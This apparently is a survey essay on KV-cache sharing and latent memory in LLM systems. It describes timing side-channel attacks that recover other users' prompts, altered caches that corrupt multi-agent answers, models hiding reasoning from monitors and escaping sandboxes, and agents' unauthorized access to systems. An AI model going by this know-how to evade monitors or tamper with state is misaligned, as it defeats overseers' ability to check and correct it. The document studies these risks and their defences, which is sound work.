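*KeyPooling* (2026) notes that common serving programs can already keep customers' caches separate, but only if the intermediary identifies which customer sent each request. A provider's promise not to share caches between organizations may therefore not protect customers who reach the provider through an intermediary.

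### Guessing unknown text and confirming known text

Finding out whether someone sent a known contract is much easier than reconstructing a private message. Researchers disagree about whether timing makes reconstruction possible.

Luo and colleagues think attackers mostly can't recover text by guessing it when the cache matches tokens in blocks. With blocks of 16 tokens, a request produces a match only if the attacker guesses all 16 correctly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

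*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists an 89% success rate for an attack called EarlyBird, which took about 113 requests per token, and 95–99% for another called PromptPeek, which took 148 to 306. PromptPeek relies on the order in which a server handles requests, since some serving software prioritizes prompts that match its cache.

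These attacks worked on caches that allowed matches one token at a time, which lets an attacker try likely words for the next position and build on each success. The serving program SGLang matches individual tokens. vLLM, another serving program, uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, and according to Addagada a recent version no longer allows single-token blocks. EarlyBird's paper, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), tested units of two to four tokens, but not 16, and found that recovery declined as units grew yet remained notable.

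Gu and colleagues tried to extract whole prompts and failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. They also note that EarlyBird ran on a local machine without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements, which an ordinary customer might not be able to do.

Templates make guessing much easier. Suppose a bank's assistant turns every request into "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number. An attacker who knows the template has 100 million possibilities to try instead of 10⁸⁰, and fewer if the first digits identify the branch. Addagada says that checking whether a particular customer's account is in the cache takes only one request, whatever the block size, because the attacker can supply the whole block. Addagada also reports that InputSnatch, an attack that fills in templates,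 had success rates of 62% for disease names and 13.5% for symptom descriptions under realistic limits on time and requests.

The claim that one request is enough seems optimistic for a real network. The template is probably in the cache already, so a correct account number adds only one more matching block of 16 tokens. At the speeds Addagada measured, that block saves less than a millisecond, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. One request could be enough if the service reported the number of cached tokens, or if a long, known text followed the account number, since a correct guess would then match all of that text.

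The argument about block size is therefore convincing for free conversation, where an attacker would have to guess 16 unknown tokens at once. It doesn't cover prompts with only one unknown detail, or attackers who only want to confirm a complete text. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) treats this kind of confirmation as the basic threat. Every reconstruction by timing is a series of such yes-or-no checks, so a defence that prevents confirmation also prevents reconstruction.

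### The cost of stopping the leak

The safest solution is to give every user a separate cache, but the server then has to prefill identical instructions and documents again for each user. Chu and colleagues found that when users' prompts overlapped to a realistic degree, this increased the wait for the first token by 8.3% to 38.9% with Llama-2-70B and by 2.3% to 8.9% with the smaller Llama-2-13B.

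Gu and colleagues still recommend keeping users' caches separate, because unrelated users seldom send long matching passages. Chen and colleagues' records support this recommendation for programming agents, where almost all reuse happened within one session, but less so for questions about shared documents, where all of it happened between sessions.

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only what it judges to be harmless. It marks each new block as private, and a background process then checks the text in up to three stages:

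1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers.
2. A small language model looks for less obvious personal information.
3. A large model decides the cases in which the small one had low confidence.

Blocks that pass become available to everyone. If requests for a block later look like an attack, the system makes it private again. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV cut the extra delay of full isolation by up to 41% and let the server process up to 2.66 times as many requests.

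*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for individual tokens. In one set of document questions, users' own words made up only 8.8% of the prompts, and a detector marked 2.3% of those words as sensitive. CachePrune shares the cached pieces that lie between sensitive tokens and leaves out the sensitive tokens themselves. The first token of the response arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing. When an attacker tried to infer the missing words from the shared ones, 2.2% of the guesses were exactly right and 6.4% had the right meaning.

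Both systems depend on a detector that makes mistakes. If it misses a diagnosis, the diagnosis goes into the shared cache like any other text.

CachePrune's shared entries may also retain traces of the sensitive tokens, as happened with the passcodes in Memento, because the model computed those entries after reading the tokens. CachePrune gives priority to pieces that depend mostly on their own tokens, which reduces the sensitive tokens' influence but doesn't rule it out. Wu and colleagues consider only attackers who detect reuse. Those attackers never see the vectors, but someone with access to the shared store would.

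*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps one shared cache and hides its effect on timing. The system counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive prefix. Once the count becomes suspicious, it delays answers so that they take as long as they would without a cache, and the GPU works on other requests in the meantime. In tests, this reduced three known attacks to about the level of guessing. Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide everything during the first few attempts, which may be enough for someone who only wants to confirm one known text.

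Another option is to share the common instructions between users and keep the rest separate. Addagada proposes adding a secret, different for each user, to the hash of the first block that may contain private information. Another user's request can then match the instructions but nothing after them. Addagada calculates that this would preserve about 93% of the time saved by full sharing when a prompt has 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, but has not measured this on a working server.

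Developers who use OpenAI's models can separate their own customers more simply, with cache keys. OpenAI advises giving each customer a distinct, stable key, such as "support:customer_123", and sending it with every request from that customer. Identical prompts under different keys then have separate cache accounting, which helps prevent what OpenAI calls cache-hit probing.

This advice is useful for a company that offers, say, a medical assistant to many clinics, but it means the clinics can no longer reuse one another's caches, even for the assistant's standard instructions. For older models, Fahey described the key as a hint about which server should handle a request, so two customers could still share a cache.

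### The claim that a cache stores no text

The collision attack can recover nearly the exact words of a prompt from cached tensors if the attacker has the model's weights and the tensors are not encrypted. OpenAI correctly states that its prompt cache holds tensors and not text, but the absence of text doesn't make the cache anonymous, any more than it would make a recording of a phone call anonymous.

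A provider that claims a cache is safer than a readable log has to rely on encryption, control over the keys and the weights, and quick deletion.

Timing attacks require even less access, since the attacker never obtains a vector. The attacker can learn what another customer wrote only because the service has kept some trace of it. A server that stored only hashes would leak in the same way if a match changed its response time.

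Latent memory that no longer matches its text is harder to attack by collision, because there may be no text whose entries resemble the stored ones. But Luo and colleagues argue that injection still works after software has removed part of a cache, since the general meaning usually survives. Injection should also work on a Cartridge, since its training prepares the model to answer questions about the text. Recurrent states may leak too. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studies observers who see only partial, noisy views of a state left by a private conversation.

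## Tests of altered caches and ways to check them

Someone with write access to the disk where an assistant stores its caches could change the numbers in the March cache, and so change how the assistant answers questions about March. The model's weights and the transcript would stay the same, so an auditor who examined only those would miss the change.

Software faults can also alter a cache. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a case in which serving software released a block of memory too early, and an unrelated later request read overwritten keys and values. In another case, a request read memory that the software had never filled, and no error message appeared. Prefix caching could then have spread the bad entries to other requests.

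### Developers who edit caches on purpose

Some developers alter caches deliberately because doing so takes little compute and changes a model's behaviour. In *Stop Calling It KV Cache*, a post on the LMCache project's blog, Jiang (2026) argues that the cache has become a form of memory that is editable and opaque to people. Jiang cites Cartridges and two methods that adjust attention. The older method, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), makes selected attention heads emphasize passages that a user has marked. The newer one, from *LLMSteer* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), has the model read a text twice behind different opening prompts, then increases attention to tokens that ranked highly both times. In one test, this raised a word-overlap score from 72.9 to 82.0. Both methods rescale attention, so they provide only indirect evidence about editing stored keys and values.

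Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cache itself. They wanted small models to reason step by step without being told to. They compared the cache entries for prompts whose examples included reasoning with those for prompts whose examples gave only answers, and averaged the differences. After the prefill of a new question, they added this average difference to the keys and values of one token in every layer:

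new value = old value + c · difference

where c sets the strength of the edit, and keys change in the same way. This single edit raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt gave 77.1%. The method did not help everywhere, and the same model's score on school mathematics fell from 68.5% to 67.2%.

An edit to the cache can also change the style of a model's work. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) shifted the cached values of Qwen3-8B towards careful programming, with more error handling, and observes that "no text produces this KV state". The edit raised the average score for such habits from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9. A written instruction was more effective, at 3.67, and a stronger edit made most of the output unusable.

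*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches extra cache entries to a few layers without changing the conversation's own cache. The entries are computed from a written reminder, such as a description of the desired tone, that never appears in the transcript. In one test, the requested style changed partway through a conversation, and the score measured how much better the replies fitted the new style than the old one. Qwen3-30B scored 0.816 with the hidden entries and 0.438 with a visible instruction, although the judged quality of its replies fell from 8.54 to 7.75. An auditor who read only the transcript would see the model's style change for no apparent reason.

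### Hidden state behind a plausible sentence

Brito and Baquero (2026) ran the most detailed test of harmful alterations, reported in *When Latent Agents Lie*. They studied a team of agents that all run the same model, usually Qwen3-4B. A planner records what evidence a question needs. Then about four specialists each read a different part of the evidence, and a coordinator combines their work into an answer.

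Each specialist sends the coordinator its full KV cache, including a few steps of "latent thought" computed as vectors rather than words. The specialist also writes a visible commitment, a short statement of its findings. A verifier can read this statement and exclude the specialist, but cannot read the cache.

Sending caches helped when every specialist was honest. On 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the necessary information among several participants, the team answered 22 correctly with caches and 15 with only the visible statements. That difference could be due to chance, but the advantage was much clearer on 7,405 HotPotQA questions, where the team scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% without them. The team transferred about 279 MB of cache for each HiddenBench question.

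Brito and Baquero then compromised one specialist per question. In one version, the specialist argued for a wrong answer in words. In the others, its visible statement could remain plausible while the researchers altered the latent-thought part of its cache. The table shows how many of the 65 questions the team still answered correctly, compared with 21 in the same series of runs without an attack:

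| Content from the compromised specialist | No check | Verifier reads the visible text | Software checks the size of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in words | 15 | 13 | Not tested |
| Random numbers in the cache | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Greatly enlarged numbers | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Numbers with reversed signs | 23 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Harmful numbers of normal size | 5 | Not reported | 5 |

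One corrupted cache could therefore make the answer wrong even when the other specialists were honest. Comparable attacks through the visible text left 18 to 21 correct answers. Reversing the signs, however, had no clear effect.

The verifier failed because it was reading the wrong thing. It also did no better than chance against the specialists that made false claims, rejecting 33 of 65 dishonest statements and 89 of 188 honest ones.

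The size check compared each specialist's keys with those of the others and excluded any specialist whose keys were more than 1.25 times the typical size. It caught every random or enlarged cache without excluding any honest specialist. Brito and Baquero chose this threshold after seeing the data, but the check also worked on all 7,405 HotPotQA questions.

An attacker who knows about the check can keep the numbers at a normal size. With access to the model's weights, Brito and Baquero found alterations that reduced the score to 5 of 65, and the check rejected none of them. They also trained a detector to recognize altered caches. When they adapted the attack to the detector, it caught none of the altered caches, and the team of specialists did slightly worse than if the software had excluded one at random.

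The most damaging alterations required a separate calculation for each question. When the researchers reused an alteration calculated for another question, the team still answered 16 questions correctly, so an attacker without the weights would probably do less harm. But a defence should not depend on the attacker lacking the weights.

### Signing a cache

Brito and Baquero's remedy does not try to judge whether a cache looks normal. It checks whether anything has changed since the specialist produced the cache, using a standard method called HMAC-SHA256. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 256 bits, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. HMAC combines the data with a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid result. The check has five steps:

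1. When a specialist finishes, the software computes the SHA-256 fingerprint of its keys and values.
2. It writes a manifest, a short record that contains this fingerprint, the identity of the specialist, the session and the model, a fingerprint of the visible statement, and a description of the tensors.
3. It computes a tag from the manifest and the secret key, and sends the tag with the cache.
4. Before the coordinator uses the cache, the software recomputes the fingerprints and the tag and compares them with the ones it received.
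5. If anything differs, the software rejects the cache.

In short,

tag = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, manifest)

Each item in the manifest prevents a different substitution. The session prevents an attacker from replacing a cache with a genuine one from another conversation, and the fingerprint of the visible statement prevents them from pairing a genuine cache with different text.

The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The earlier attack runs had not saved the complete tensors, so this test used recorded descriptions and identities of the caches. In separate tests on real tensors, the software rejected a change to a single number, a wrong session and a wrong key. SHA-256 is well established, so the missing tensors matter less than how an operator would protect the key, which the study did not examine.

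Rejecting a cache leaves the coordinator with less evidence. When the software dropped one specialist's cache and continued with the others, the team answered 22 of the 65 HiddenBench questions correctly. When it replaced the rejected cache with visible text, the team answered 12 correctly. On 100 HotPotQA questions, dropping the cache gave 45 correct answers and replacing it with text gave 46, compared with 47 without an attack. Recovery might be worse on tasks where every specialist's evidence is essential.

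A valid tag proves that the cache is the one the key holder signed, but not that it was harmless when signed. If an attacker controls the specialist, the specialist can sign a harmful cache and the check will accept it. The check will also accept a cache that a software fault corrupted before signing.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, try to narrow this gap with a watermark, a faint pattern that a specialist adds to its keys and values using its own secret key. The verifier detected the pattern in all 1,500 transfers they tested, with no false positives, and could identify which layers an attacker had changed. However, a compromised specialist still has its secret key and can watermark a harmful cache. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that checks at later stages only partly solve this problem.

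Signing suits both caches stored on disk and caches sent between agents. The encryption scheme by Yi and colleagues checks the model, owner, request and preceding text before it releases a stored cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a fingerprint for every shared block, which the server checks each time it reuses the block. If the fingerprint does not match, the server discards the block and reruns the prefill. A fingerprint without a key is enough to catch accidental errors, but an attacker who can write to both the cache and its fingerprint can replace both.

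When a cache serves as long-term memory, it may grow over several months of a conversation. An attacker could then replace the current cache with an older one from the same conversation, which would still have a valid tag. To prevent this, the manifest would need a version number, and the software would need a protected record of the latest version.

### Rebuilding a cache from its text

An auditor can recompute a cache from its text to check whether it was correct when someone signed it. Comparing the two versions detects any edit larger than ordinary rounding differences, no matter who made it. The comparison would probably expose the harmful caches that passed Brito and Baquero's size check, because the auditor would know what each number should be, not just its usual size.

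Pustovit's experiments support the principle. Two models answered 700 questions in total, once with the relevant text in the prompt and once with a saved cache of it, and every pair of answers was identical. But accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points when Pustovit left out the formatting markers that chat software places around messages. An auditor therefore needs these markers as well as the text.

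The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, and Kfir and Kfir also plan to use one in their tests. Zhang (2026) found in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* that loading a cache instead of running a new prefill changed the model's next-token scores by at most 0.02 and left all 24 generated tokens the same. When Zhang rounded a cache to 8 bits, only 16 of 32 tokens matched, so the rebuilt copy would need the same rounding.

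*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) offers a way to set the tolerance. It compares two valid ways of computing the same conversation, and builds the cache three times by each. It then calculates

excess disagreement = agreement among repeated builds − agreement between the two methods

An auditor could rebuild a cache several times and treat the stored one as suspicious only if it differs from the rebuilt copies more than they differ from one another. The auditor should compare the keys and values themselves, not just the model's next word.

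Checking a cache by rebuilding it is slow mainly because it requires a full prefill. On a laptop, Zhang's model took 14.71 seconds to process 3,774 tokens, but only 0.296 seconds to take one step with a cache already in memory. Rebuilding the cache at every use would remove the reason for keeping it. Checking a random 5% of uses would add about 0.74 seconds per use on average, but each use of an altered cache would have only a 5% chance of being checked.

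A better arrangement is to rebuild the cache once, before signing it, and check only the tag after that. This would also help with Zhang's proposal for a market in which publishers sell ready-made caches of their documents. Zhang's software checks that a purchased cache has the right model and number format, but not that it matches the document. Buyers would save nothing if each had to rebuild the cache to check this, but one trusted auditor could rebuild and sign it for all of them.

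A match shows only that the cache came from the text. If the text contains false claims or malicious instructions, an exact cache will contain them too, so someone still has to read the text. To rebuild the caches of Brito and Baquero's specialists, the auditor would need each specialist's full input, not just the visible statement, and would have to repeat its latent-thought steps in the same way.

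The check requires the text and, for a Cartridge or compacted cache, a procedure that the operator can repeat. A deliberate edit is easier to verify if the developer has recorded it. An auditor could verify the edit by Belitsky and colleagues by rebuilding the original cache, adding the recorded difference at the same strength and comparing the result with the stored cache.

### Which check answers which question

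When an operator can't rebuild a cache, a probe may still find a particular fact in it, but only if the probe was trained to detect that kind of fact. An expiry date limits how long an altered cache can affect the model, though it doesn't detect the alteration.

| Check | Question it answers | Exact cache with its text | Cache without its text | Trained or compacted memory | Deliberately edited cache |
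|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed digest | Has the state changed since signing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it does not reveal edits made before signing |
| Rebuild | Does the state match its source? | Yes, within a tolerance | No | Only if the operator can repeat the procedure | Only with a record of the edit |
| Probe | Does the state contain a particular fact or concept? | Partly, but reading the text is more reliable | Partly | Only with a probe that works on this kind of memory | Partly, if the probe looks for the right concept |
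| Expiry | When must the system stop using the state? | Works, and the operator can rebuild the cache | Works, but the memory is lost | Works, but replacing the memory requires the source and new training or compaction | Works, but the developer must repeat the edit to keep its effect |

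## Arguments about persistent memory that people cannot read

Some AI safety researchers worry more about what an AI system might remember by itself than about tampering. They argue that any lasting memory can change how a system behaves after its developer has tested it, and that storing that memory as vectors could also hide the change from people. Privacy advocates have separate concerns about assistants that remember their users.

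### Memory that changes a tested system

If a model's weights stay the same and every session starts afresh, tests before release remain a fair guide to how it will behave. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory undermines this. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and alignment is the match between a system's goals and what people intend.) By memory, Herd means learning that happens after release and lasts beyond one session. The argument has four premises:

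1. Memory makes an AI agent much more useful, so companies will build it in.
2. The agent will store conclusions that it reaches itself, as well as facts that people give it.
3. Some of these conclusions will change how it applies its goals.
4. Developers can't easily block those conclusions without also blocking useful learning.

If all four are true, an agent can drift away from the behaviour that its developer tested.

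To support the first premise, Herd compares today's agents to a person who cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn to avoid the common mistakes. To support the third, Herd imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. It concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion. Its goals haven't changed, but it now applies them to different beings. The fourth premise is plausible because an agent would remember how to hide an action in the same way it remembers where to file a report.

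Events have supported the first two premises. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but Claude can now keep its own notes. The evidence for the third premise is anecdotal. Some chatbots have called themselves "Nova" and claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and some people attribute this to ChatGPT's memory feature. Herd had not studied these reports closely or reproduced them. To test the premise, Herd proposes having an agent with memory act in a text-based virtual world while researchers track its beliefs and values. The published tests of M+, MemDefrag and Cartridges measure recall and question answering, so they don't address the third premise.

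None of the premises requires latent memory. A sentence in a notes file can change an agent's later behaviour just as a vector can. Herd lists three kinds of memory agents could use: summaries of the current task, retrieval from a store of past inputs and outputs, and further training of the weights.

Latent memory mainly affects the fourth premise. Herd suggests that developers could review what an agent is about to learn. A reviewer who finds the note "AI systems count as people" can delete it, but a Cartridge or an M+ memory pool may not contain any such sentence. Changed weights have the same drawback.

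Some latent memories can also drift even when no new information is added. When O'Neill repeatedly compacted medical records, the model's answers became less accurate even though nobody had changed the records. By contrast, an assistant that loads an unaltered March cache in June starts from exactly the state it had in March, so any drift must come from later conversations, which also have transcripts.

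### Readable reasoning as a safeguard

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out step by step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading it gives people a rare opportunity to notice bad intentions. An automated monitor can read the steps and block a harmful action. When models misbehaved in tests, their reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

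Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal a plan. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it, although this tendency could disappear. They also have to write it out on hard enough tasks, because information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of its input. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory.

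By the same reasoning, an exact cache does not weaken the safeguard. When the model processes a new question, each layer reads only its own cached entries and still passes its results up to the next layer. Loading the March cache therefore allows no more unwritten reasoning than rereading the March transcript.

The safeguard weakens if software feeds top-layer vectors back into the bottom layer. A model with 36 layers that does this 40 times can pass information through up to 1,440 layers without producing any text. Saving the resulting cache would preserve the results of reasoning that nobody could read. Korbak and colleagues warn that models designed to reason in vectors might lose the safety advantage of written reasoning.

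They also acknowledge that monitoring has limits even when a model reasons in text. A chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens inside the model, some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and advanced models may learn to disguise their plans. They therefore recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety measures. They ask developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when choosing a model's design.

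### How well monitoring works now

Monitoring has become less reliable since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had examined the risk earlier in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), drawing partly on 25 expert interviews.

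*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

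In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so this result is not evidence against monitoring the model's reasoning.

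OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought. It finds that better text prediction and some architectural changes can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

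Astra's design has caused a dispute. According to a leak published by The Information and discussed in the forum post *What is neuralese?*, Astra passes vectors repeatedly through some of its layers but still needs written reasoning to work well. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors instead of words.) According to the post, OpenAI responded that the number of unwritten steps is small and that reading a model's reasoning was never going to be a permanent solution. The post replies that outsiders can't check the number of steps, and compares giving up readable reasoning now to replacing job interviews with brain scans that don't yet work. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

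Being harder to monitor does not by itself make a model more dangerous. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes models that may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The decline in monitorability may also be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to reason more openly made it easier to monitor. That paper does not establish whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

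If models do more of their thinking without words, overseers learn less from reading their reasoning, so they would lose less information to latent memory than they would have in 2025. But written notes passed between sessions would also become more valuable to overseers, because they may be among the few readable records left.

### Long-term memos and agents that exchange caches

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra earlier raised the possibility that an AI system could leave itself long-term memos that people can't read. A forum post from August 2026, *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, summarizes the idea as a single agent carrying its thoughts forward through time because this is efficient. The post describes the same danger in LatentMAS, a method that lets a team of agents exchange caches instead of written messages.

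Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of the same model work as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions. Instead of writing a plan, it takes its top-layer vector, converts it into an input vector and feeds it back into the first layer. It can do this up to 80 times.
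2. The software takes the planner's whole KV cache, including the entries from these latent steps, and places it in front of the critic's cache in every layer.
3. The critic and the refiner add latent steps of their own and pass the cache on.
4. The solver writes the answer in words.

The conversion in the first step is a multiplication by a fixed matrix:

input vector = top-layer vector · W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in

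W_in and W_out are the model's existing tables of input and output vectors for its vocabulary, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. The method therefore needs no training.

On nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model. Most of that gain came from using a team, since LatentMAS was only 2.8% more accurate than the same team exchanging text, or 4.6% in a version where subject experts report to a summarizer. But it was about four times faster and produced 71–84% fewer tokens.

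Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately with Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (MBPP+) and medical exam questions (MedQA):

| How agents reason | What they pass on | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In text | Text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| In text | Caches | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| In vectors | The last 128 tokens of decoded text | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
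| In vectors | Caches | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Agents that reasoned in text did slightly worse when they passed on caches. Keeping the whole process in text would have reduced accuracy only a little on two of the three tests, and by about five points on programming. The main incentive to use LatentMAS is therefore its speed. Zou and colleagues calculate that a single latent step could in theory carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the model, but the modest gains in accuracy suggest that the agents used little of that capacity.

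*Persistent Latent Misalignment* warns that an agent could form a harmful plan during its latent steps and pass it to the next agent without putting it into words. The plan might become more harmful with each handover. The post acknowledges that nobody has studied how such thoughts develop over long periods.

As Zou and colleagues describe it, LatentMAS uses its caches to work on one question, not as memory for later ones. *SkillMem* (2026) adds an external collection of skills to a LatentMAS team, which is closer to stored memory. Keeping the caches themselves would take a lot of space, and the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) names the amount of data agents must transfer as the method's main limitation.

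The argument that latent memory would let dangerous plans persist unseen depends on six premises, and only some of them have experimental support:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning can reveal harmful intentions | Supported, although recent models can do more without it |
| A system can carry forward information that its visible text omits | Supported by the passcodes that researchers recovered from Memento's summaries |
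| Hidden information in a cache can change another agent's answer | Supported by Brito and Baquero's tests, in which researchers altered the caches |
| Developers will adopt latent memory because it is efficient | Plausible, given the speed of LatentMAS, but the tests used small open models |
| A model will form a harmful plan in its latent steps without anyone putting it there | Conjecture |
| The plan will survive or grow over many handovers | Conjecture |

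The closest evidence is against the last premise, since the passcode traces in Memento faded from one summary to the next. But a passcode does not help a model solve a mathematics problem. A plan that each agent found useful and developed further might last much longer.

### Replies to the case against latent memory

The fear of unreadable memos is misplaced for an exact cache stored with its complete text, as in Kfir and Kfir's proposed assistant.

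An auditor could check a cache with latent steps for tampering by repeating the steps, which involve no random choices, but would still not know what the vectors mean. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes between reasoning that omits the relevant information, reasoning that is too hard to understand, and monitors that misjudge a clear statement. A latent memory could contain everything an overseer needs and still be too hard to understand.

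Defenders of latent memory can also point out that readable text misleads people. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on research in which monitoring could fail when a model's reasoning was the main clue to its misbehaviour. This is a serious objection to relying on a chain of thought, but a weaker objection to text memory. A model can act on a plan it left out of its written reasoning, because the plan may exist in its internal vectors. If the software then deletes the cache and keeps only written notes, any plan missing from the notes is lost unless the model thinks of it again. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that removing stored caches does not guarantee statelessness, since outputs fed back as inputs can also carry state.

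Another reply is that people can learn to read the vectors. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Zou and colleagues offer a simpler "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context while its latent steps go to the next agent. They checked 100 mathematics problems by hand. The debug text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

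In one failure, the question said that a doll cost the same as three action figures. The refiner's debug text added the price of a toy car, and the solver then answered $54 instead of $50. A developer could use the debug text to find the mistake.

However, the debug text is a second attempt at the same task, not a translation of the latent steps. The two could agree simply because some problems are harder than others. None of the agents was concealing a plan, so the test does not show whether the text would reveal one. Trained probes have found specific facts in caches, but only when researchers knew what to look for. For now, these methods can supplement a readable record but can't replace it.

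The most practical reply is that operators can limit how long latent memory lasts and where it is used. An expiry date limits how long any drift can continue, and commercial prompt caches usually last a day at most. A memory meant to last for months can't expire that quickly, but an operator can periodically rebuild it from its source text, which removes anything that did not come from that text. Limiting each cache to one project prevents a problem in one cache from affecting other projects.

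These measures answer most of the safety case if the operator keeps the text and pays for the rebuilding. But companies that want latent memory for its efficiency also have a reason to skip both. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize it. They begin with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents like these passed their plans to one another as vectors and nobody kept the inputs, investigators would have a record of what the agents did but not of what they had told one another.

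### Privacy and assistants that remember

Even a memory that works as intended raises privacy concerns. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) argues that an assistant with a long memory collects a lot of personal information, that this information makes AI systems more persuasive, and that users have not properly agreed to this. Memory could therefore make an assistant better at manipulating its user.

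The second premise has the most evidence. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum, tailored to each person's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model had inferred from old posts. In preliminary results, these arguments were up to six times as persuasive as those written by people. The forum's users had not known about the experiment, and after they complained, the researchers did not pursue publication. Ireri also cites a randomized trial in which a model with personal information about its opponents won more agreement in debates. None of the studies tested an assistant with months of memory, so the claim that such an assistant would be even more persuasive is an extrapolation.

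Ireri objects on grounds of consent that OpenAI turned memory on automatically for free users outside the EU and that Google also made personalization the default. OpenAI has said it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information such as health details, but Ireri finds this too vague to tell users what ChatGPT does remember.

Ireri also argues that people normally tell different things to a doctor, an employer and a friend, but may tell a general assistant all of them. Ireri therefore favours memory limited to one project, which both OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

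These concerns about persuasion, consent and the mixing of contexts are about memory in ordinary files, but they also apply when an assistant stores vectors instead of sentences. Vectors make it harder for users to see what the assistant has stored, correct a mistake or delete one fact. A company whose assistant uses a trained memory may not know exactly what that memory has retained and so can't tell users, which makes informed consent harder.

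Keeping projects separate is easy if each has its own cache, but harder in a system like M+, where entries about a work project could contain traces of what the user said earlier about an illness.

Privacy and safety also conflict over the transcript, which an auditor wants the operator to keep and a user may want deleted. Deleting only the transcript would serve neither well, because an intruder might still recover the text from the cache, and the auditor could no longer use the transcript to check the cache.
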